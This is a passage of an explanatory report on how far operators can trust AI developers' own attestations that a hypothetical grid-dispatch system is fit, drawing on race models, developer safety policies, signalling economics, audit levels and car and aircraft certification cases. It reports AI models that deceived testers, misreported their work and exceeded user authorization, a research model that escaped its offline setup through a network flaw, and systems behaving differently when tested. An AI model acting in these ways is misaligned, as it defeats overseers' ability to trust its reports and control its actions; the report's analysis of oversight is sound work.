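Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

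*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 per team. If both chose total safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Both would prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone, because the first team to take full precautions would usually lose.

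The report also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ = 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

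More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely throughout the table. So does knowing the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak compensates by taking risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is less cautious when its lead is small.

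This result matters for the system cards that developers publish, which are full of capability scores, the kind of information that speeds up the race in the model. Statements about precautions could have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow, but the agreement would depend on each team believing the others' statements about safety. It would also tempt each team to promise total safety and quietly choose less. In the two-team case, if both are at total safety, a team that secretly cuts its safety slightly gains twice what it loses.

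These results depend on several assumptions. In the model, caution always slows a team down, but in practice a grid operator might pay more for a system that the developer had tested longer. Only the first team to finish wins anything, though real developers sell competing models side by side. The model has no courts, customers or regulators, and teams choose their level of safety only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which only players who skip safety bear the risk. If the model of Armstrong and colleagues used that assumption, and losers kept 1 − *e* whatever happened to the winner, the first formula would become *s* = µ/*n* + 1 − *e*. For five teams with enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster would then fall from 60 to 30 per cent. With full enmity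 it would stay the same, since losers get nothing either way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a terrible disaster would not make competing teams slow down if everyone shared the disaster and the winner gained a large advantage. A company that expects its rival to take the risk anyway does little to protect itself by waiting. This argument applies to catastrophes, whereas a bad dispatch system would harm one region, and a contract or a court could make its developer pay. The race should therefore distort claims about fitness for authority less, provided the developer is in fact made to pay.

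### Promises that depend on rivals

One developer's own policy now includes the model's reasoning. Anthropic had called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company as citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from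 regulators.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. It said that tests often left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", neither clearly past a threshold nor clearly short of it, and that one company could not meet the strictest security standards alone.

The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause in the pledge's footnotes. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong comments on the post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees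 saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company, and adds that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. A developer that attests only that it follows its own policy can keep the statement true by rewriting the policy.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk if it has a clear lead, but only until it loses that lead. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict for a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors if all those near the frontier have strong safeguards. Otherwise it promises to keep its existing protections, publish nonbinding safety goals, and issue a risk report every three to six months. A later revision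 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The change makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about risk. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is high and release the model anyway. If its argument for doing so relies heavily on the risk that competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a worrying report will not draw the same reaction. They still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Some observers now consider such commitments worthless, thezvi reports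 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI need not do so. But if several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their requirements, and each would be judging the others' safeguards from outside. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

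Stelling and colleagues' scores show how much discretion the frameworks leave companies. The group graded each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion and marked down phrases that left a company free to do nothing. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came highest with 34 per cent, for the version of its framework before the rewrite, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The scores measure only what companies write down, so a careful company that writes little will do badly. The group also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

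The youth of the field cannot fully explain the low scores. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where copying would give 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Appointing an executive responsible for risk requires no scientific advance, yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The companies may have wanted to keep their options open, or feared that detailed promises would create legal liability.

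### Models held back

Developers can choose to withhold a finished model that they could sell, despite competition. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

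GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding work without help, and OpenAI had made it less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to choose between making the model persistent and keeping it within its authorization. A grid operator would face the same choice, because a dispatch system that never gives up on a shortage might loosen a limit without being told to.

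The day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1. The timing was commercially awkward, but OpenAI had other models to offer. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and promised more soon. Dropping one of several models costs a company less than dropping its only one. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose incomplete reports on its own work resemble one of the faults for which it had shelved GPT-6.1. The lapses may have been milder or rarer in the later model, but in both cases OpenAI itself decided what level was acceptable.

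On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, and in September the heads of both companies called for slower development.

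These pauses are harder for outsiders to assess than the shelved release, because the public never sees how much training a company would otherwise have done. Disclosures are easier to assess. When OpenAI made its July disclosure, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. No victim had announced the September incident before OpenAI did, so that disclosure is better evidence of candour. The disclosures also worked against OpenAI, since California's lawsuit cites the company's own count of incidents.

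### Why a developer might hold back

OpenAI says it was being careful. Jain said that the company sets an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had endorsed the call for slower development, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI also found the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, and it could have released the model and described them in a system card.

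Legal exposure could have led to the same decision. If a company's own tests show that a model exceeds its authorization, those records would help anyone the model later harmed to sue the company. Nobody quoted by Rai, Mint or Israel National News offers this explanation, though California's lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real. If so, OpenAI would hold back only where it had a record of the fault, and might become less willing to look for faults.

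One LessWrong commenter complained that people were discussing Anthropic's weaker policy without mentioning how much the company's chief executive stood to gain when it listed its shares. The commenter was explaining a loss of caution, but the same stake could also encourage caution, because a scandal just before a listing would be expensive and a well-publicised refusal to release a model might reassure investors. Since an interest in the share price can explain both weakening a policy and withholding a model, neither decision is good evidence that the share price was the motive.

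Others see an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would damage start-ups. Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, and they have asked for rules that bind everyone. After the shelving, OpenAI said that states should adopt rules for the whole industry rather than for a single company, and the next day it joined five other companies in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. But Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and under the race model even a sincerely cautious company has a reason to want its rivals bound. A wish to hold back smaller rivals also explains the call for rules better than it explains the shelving, since withholding one's own model does nothing to slow a start-up.

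Several of these motives could have been at work in the same company, or in the same person, but they differ in how long the caution would last. A company that fears lawsuits will become less cautious if the law becomes more lenient, and one protecting a share listing may do so once it has listed. The clearest evidence would be how OpenAI handles faults known only inside the company, and the evaluators now working in its offices are better placed than the public to see that.

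## When the word of an interested party is good evidence

A grid operator will seldom learn whether the developer of Dispatch 3 vouches for it out of confidence or to meet a sales target. The operator can still judge how strong the developer's signature is as evidence if it can estimate how often the developer would sign for an unfit system.

Suppose that before hearing from the developer, the operator gives Dispatch 3 a 70 per cent chance of being fit to cut off customers. Suppose also that the developer always attests to a fit system and attests to an unfit one with probability *q*. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives the chance that an attested system is fit:

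P(fit | attested) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*)

If the developer would vouch for nine unfit systems in ten, its attestation raises the operator's confidence that the system is fit from 70 per cent to about 72. If it would vouch for only one in ten, the figure rises to about 96. The signed attestation is identical in both cases. To reach 99 per cent, the operator would need a developer that vouches for fewer than one unfit system in 42.

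Honest mistakes count towards *q* as much as lies do. A developer that never lies but fails to notice half of its unfit systems has a *q* of 0.5, and its attestation raises the operator's confidence only to 82 per cent. The result also depends on the operator's starting confidence. If that were 10 per cent, because few systems had ever been fit for such a job, even a *q* of 0.1 would raise it only to about 53 per cent.

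The operator can't observe *q*, but economists have studied the conditions that keep it low.

### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if making it would be no harder or riskier for the speaker if it were false. An unsigned line on a company's website calling Dispatch 3 safe comes close. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that even an interested party's cheap talk can carry a little information if its interests are close enough to the listener's.

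Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the operator wants to give the system authority equal to its quality. The developer knows the quality and wants the system to have 0.1 more authority than that. If the operator believed the developer's exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each one, so the operator won't believe them.

A cruder report can still be credible. Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", with the line at 0.3. The operator gives a low system authority of 0.15, the middle of its range, and a high system 0.65. A developer whose system sits exactly at 0.3 wants it to have 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. Below 0.3 the developer prefers the result of saying "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie.

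If the developer wants *b* more authority for the system than the operator does, the cutoff for a "high" rating is ½ − 2*b*. At *b* = 0.25 the cutoff reaches zero, so every system is rated "high" and the rating tells the operator nothing. When *b* is below 1/12, the developer can credibly use three grades. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, honest communication always takes the form of coarse grades, and that the listener usually does better as the two sides' preferences converge.

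A developer that earns money only when its system gets authority will want it to have as much as possible, however good or bad the system is, so the developer's unsupported word is no evidence that the system is fit. A developer that has to run the system itself and pay for the blackouts has interests much closer to the operator's. The operator could believe that developer on a broad question, such as whether the system is ready to act without approval, but shouldn't take its word for a precise figure, such as one departure in 1,000 runs.

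### Costly signals

Some acts are more informative than words because an unfit party would not find them worth doing. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able applicants find it easier to earn a degree. A degree can therefore identify able applicants even if the course teaches nothing the employer needs.

The developer of Dispatch 3 could do something similar by promising the operator $100 million if the system mishandles a real shortage in its first three years. Suppose a fit system has a 2 per cent chance of doing so and an unfit one has a 40 per cent chance. The promise would cost the developer an expected $2 million if the system is fit and $40 million if it is unfit. If the contract is worth $20 million to the developer, only the developer of a fit system gains by making the offer, so the operator can infer fitness from the offer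 without understanding the software.

A developer that is sincerely wrong about its system would make the same offer to pay for failures as one that is right, so the offer alone doesn't show that the system is good. The offer is also poor evidence if the company would go bankrupt before it could pay. And the expense has to differ between good and bad systems. A lavish safety conference costs the same for both, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

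Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, examines cases in which people can lie but have some reason not to, such as an audit that catches some lies, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. That reason gets stronger as the lie gets bigger. In the outcomes Kartik analyses, almost every speaker exaggerates. Listeners expect this and discount every claim, so on average they aren't fooled, but a speaker who tells the plain truth does badly because listeners discount that too. The best speakers can't exaggerate beyond the top of the scale, so they make the same highest claims as slightly less good speakers, and listeners can't tell them apart. As the reasons not to lie get stronger, the exaggeration shrinks and most speakers come close to telling the truth.

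The strongest claim an officer can sign is that the system is fit. If the penalty for exaggeration is modest, the makers of excellent systems and of passable ones will both sign it. A statement of failure rates could make it easier to tell them apart because it allows a wider range of claims.

Kartik also asks whether a decision-maker should hand a decision to the better-informed party or listen to that party and then decide. Earlier work on cheap talk had found that handing it over is better unless their interests are far apart. In Kartik's main example, when lying has serious enough consequences for the informed party, listening and then deciding can be better however far apart their interests are. This favours leaving authorization with the grid operator, as long as the developer faces consequences for misleading it.

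### Withheld results

A seller who cannot lie about a test result may still be able to withhold it. Milgrom argued in *Good news and bad news* (1981) that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman developed the same line of argument that year.

Suppose systems have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers assume that a seller who doesn't publish a score has the average, 0.5. Every seller with a higher score then publishes it. Only sellers below 0.5 stay silent, so buyers lower their assumption to 0.25, and every seller above 0.25 publishes. The assumption keeps falling until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing. If this worked for AI developers, nobody would need to compel them to disclose anything.

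It depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a score. Suppose they think that the developer has run the test with probability *r*, and otherwise knows nothing. A silent developer may then simply not have tested, and one with a poor score can hide among those that haven't. It hides any score below a threshold *x*, which equals the score that buyers expect of a silent developer:

*x* = [(1 − *r*)/2 + *rx*²/2] / [(1 − *r*) + *rx*]

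When *r* is 0.5, *x* is about 0.41, so the developer hides the worst 41 per cent of results. Even when buyers are 90 per cent sure that the developer ran the test, it hides the worst 24 per cent.

Outsiders usually know much less than that about what a developer has found. OpenAI's silence in June 2026 about the test models that had reached the open internet couldn't count against the company, because hardly anyone outside it could have known there was something to report.

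An operator can fix the argument by finding out which results exist. If its contract with the developer lists the tests before anyone runs them, the operator will notice when a result is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Financial auditors already do this, and they can because they know what they asked to see.

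### When a developer declines to vouch

By the same reasoning, a developer's refusal to vouch is usually stronger evidence than its endorsement. Suppose the operator again starts out 70 per cent confident that a system is fit, and the developer vouches for 98 per cent of fit systems and 90 per cent of unfit ones. An endorsement raises the operator's confidence to about 72 per cent. A refusal lowers it to about 32 per cent, because the developer is five times as likely to refuse when the system is unfit (10 per cent against 2).

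A developer has an interest in endorsing its own system, so its refusal to do so is stronger evidence than its endorsement. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults found in its own tests, outsiders could accept that the faults were real without having to determine why the company had been cautious. Admissions that do a company little harm deserve less weight. A developer may confess a small fault to make the rest of its report more believable, or decline to vouch for a cheap system to sell a more expensive one.

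A refusal is also weaker evidence that a system is unfit if the developer would refuse for unrelated reasons. If its lawyers block one in ten attestations whether or not the system is fit, a refusal leaves the operator 70 per cent confident that it is.

A developer's past refusals to vouch help an operator estimate *q*. Suppose a developer has vouched for all 20 separate systems it has put forward. If 30 per cent of such systems are unfit, the chance that all 20 were fit is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. Unless the developer repaired the unfit ones before vouching for them, it has almost certainly vouched for at least one unfit system.

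### How a layperson can judge experts

Few members of a grid operator's board could assess a claim about how a model learned to behave. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how people in this position can be justified in trusting one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence they might have: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

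Arguments are hard for a layperson to judge because their premises are often as obscure as their conclusions. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other instead. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves some unanswered. But a quick and polished answer may only show good coaching, and a developer can afford good coaches. Credentials don't help much yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing a scheme to accredit auditors of frontier AI.

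Evidence about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The gap gives readers reason to treat a favourable company-funded report as weaker evidence and an unfavourable one as stronger. It doesn't prove that the companies distorted anything, since they may have paid for studies of the drugs most likely to work.

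Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. He argues that laypeople can use them even when they can't judge an expert's current claims, because some claims become easy to check with time. Hardly anyone today can confirm that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to. Similarly, a claim that Dispatch 3 will hold the frequency through next winter's storms can be checked after the winter. But severe shortages are rare and developers replace their models often, so the record may belong to a system that the operator can no longer buy.

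The agreement of other experts can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. A second opinion supports the first only if it meets this condition:

P(second agrees | first says fit, and it is fit) > P(second agrees | first says fit, and it is unfit)

A second expert's agreement with the first adds no evidence if the second is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong. This is true even if the second agrees only 40 per cent of the time.

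The word of a developer with a *q* of 0.9 brought the operator's confidence that the system is fit to 72 per cent. A consultant who repeats the developer's conclusion does not change that figure. If an examiner passes every fit system and catches half of the unfit ones that the developer let through, the examiner's agreement raises the figure to 84 per cent. If the examiner catches nine in ten, it rises to 96 per cent, which the operator would also reach by hearing only from a developer with a *q* of 0.1.

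Guerrero (2016) asks what a layperson should do when every available expert may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are. Many people who understand frontier models work for companies that sell them, so a grid operator may well face this problem. The operator's best protection is to rely on claims that someone else could show to be false.

### Making a claim checkable

A claim is checkable only if another examiner can repeat the test. The 60 simulations in the Dispatch 3 statement are of little use to an examiner who lacks the simulator, its settings and the exact version of the model. Brundage and colleagues report that many evaluations depend on unpublished prompts or undocumented settings, and that small differences in how testers run them can change the results substantially. But a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare its system for it, so examiners also need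 private tests that they run where the developer can't watch.

Examiners need enough access to know what they are testing. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate audit can mislead. Auditors may examine a company's best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere. They may examine the right model but with different tools or filters than customers use. Or they may approve each part of a system separately when the parts are dangerous in combination. For Dispatch 3, the examiner would have to confirm that the model in the control room is the one that was tested, with the same permissions.

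The developer also has to claim something specific. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside work on frontier AI has mostly measured systems and seldom verified companies' claims, partly because the claims have been too vague to verify.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an audit can support a claim. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

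| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
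| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
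| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

The readiness dates for AAL-2 and above assumed new investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

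AAL-1 auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. To that extent they resemble Goldman's followers, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the developer of Dispatch 3 ran 20 sets of simulations and published only the best, an AAL-1 audit would probably miss this, but an AAL-2 audit is meant to catch it. A grid operator that plans to let the system act without approval has good reason to insist on AAL-2.

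The levels describe how confident auditors are in a conclusion, whatever its subject, so even an AAL-4 audit of catastrophic risk would not settle whether a system is fit to hold authority. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, so its recommendations come from interested parties too. Readers can judge the table without relying on the co-authors' word, because it lists what each kind of audit would miss.

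### Auditors whom the developer pays

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to please the developer, because a harsh report may lose it the next contract and, in AI, access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They mention payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy as alternatives, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

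Some of the best evidence comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions on three visits a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

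The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund, at first a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the engineers': 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

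Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Engineers who measured the same plants found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. Even if every plant that the auditors reported as over the limit really was, they passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that exceeded it. Their *q* was therefore at least 0.88, close to the 0.9 that made the developer's attestation nearly worthless.

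Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules they were about 80 per cent less likely to do so. If auditors never reported a clean reading as excessive, the share of excessive readings they passed as clean fell from about 65 per cent to about 14 per cent. An operator who started out 70 per cent confident would then be 78 per cent confident after a clean report under the old system, and 94 per cent confident after one under the new rules.

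Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the rules did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of plants within the limits barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, though the researchers did not randomise that step. False reporting continued at a lower rate. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

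Parts of the package would be hard to copy for AI. Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and their organisations tend to specialise. Gujarat also had numerical limits and a standard way to measure smoke, and nothing comparable exists for fitness to hold authority. A central fund and repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first auditor's tests on Dispatch 3, and the first auditor's fee could depend on how closely the results match.

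The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. A developer has less to fear from a bad audit if its customers buy anyway. A grid operator can create some of that pressure by choosing the auditor, paying the auditor from a fund the developer doesn't control, and refusing to authorize Dispatch 3 if the developer won't let the auditor in.

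## How self-certification has worked in aviation, cars, finance and software

Grid operators would not be the first to rely on a manufacturer's word. Carmakers, aircraft builders, chief executives and defence contractors have all vouched for their own products or conduct, and in several cases someone later checked their statements against the facts. For each case, the useful questions are what the signer attested, what a later check found, what consequences a false statement had and what changed afterwards. The cases are not a fair sample, because false statements are more likely than true ones to make news and leave court records. They can show how self-certification fails, but not how often.

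### American cars, where the maker's word is the rule

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a new model once it has itself certified that each vehicle meets federal minimum standards for safety performance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before they are built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, but it can order or encourage a recall if they violate its standards.

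The official check comes after carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes an office that randomly tests new vehicles, inspects compliance and reviews import data. Because of these checks, the American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for carmakers, calls the label "self-certification" misleading. The lobby has an interest in making the system sound strict, but the agency also says that it checks compliance.

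Self-certification by carmakers depends on standards that are specific enough to test. In a Federal Register notice, NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test conditions and procedures in the standards apply to its own compliance testing, so a carmaker knows what the agency will measure and how. But NHTSA also confirmed that makers need not design vehicles so that the agency can run those tests on them. A company can therefore certify an unusual vehicle that the official test doesn't fit, which makes the certificate harder to check. A certificate for an AI system that cuts off customers would also be hard to check, because no official test exists for such a system.

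Recalls are also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service gives a completion rate of 67 per cent for recalls between 2010 and 2014, so many defective vehicles stayed on the road. That figure is old, and Congress has since extended the recall rules to rental fleets. Even so, the system depends on someone noticing most serious mistakes, rather than on the maker always being right, and on the maker then being able to repair most of the cars.

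### Volkswagen and the test it knew was coming

The procedure for exhaust emissions is stricter. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that, under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its vehicles will meet the limits. Every vehicle sold also needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA.

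Under this system, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that exceeded the emissions limits. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software detected when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles. The EPA's September 2015 notice of violation covered model years back to 2009.

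Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because cars fitted with it pass that test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring what the cars emitted in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found raised emissions in both older and newer models, although the two used different technology to clean the exhaust. Questions raised by their results led regulators to the software.

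The EPA changed its procedure long before Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017. *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (The Auto Channel, 2015) reports that a week after the notice of violation, the agency told manufacturers it was adding evaluations to look for software it calls defeat devices.

Somebody at Volkswagen wrote the software, so somebody there knew the certificate was false. Evaluation awareness could make Dispatch 3's certificate false without its developer knowing. The remedy is similar in both cases. The grid operator would have to compare the system's orders in real shortages with its orders in simulated ones, and treat a large difference as a fault even if every simulated result was good. This comparison is harder than the one for cars, because anyone with the right instrument can measure exhaust on any day, but severe shortages are rare.

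### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

An aircraft maker needs the regulator to approve a design before selling the aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. But the FAA had delegated part of the work to Boeing. It allowed certain Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, to confirm on its behalf that systems and designs met its requirements. Boeing paid these employees to work for it while they checked its work for the FAA.

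Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, reconstructs what Boeing employees had known.

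In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS, and Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor.

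In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure" from their employer, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the ten-second test, but it had no duty to do so, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with regulations.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General also found, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. An aircraft could therefore be truthfully certified as meeting the requirements and still be unsafe, because the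 requirements did not fit what was new about it.

MCAS also bears on developers' claims that people can override their systems. Pilots could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut power to the part of the tail it moved. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention the switches, and the next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Boeing had assumed that pilots would cope with an MCAS malfunction, but most of them didn't know the system existed.

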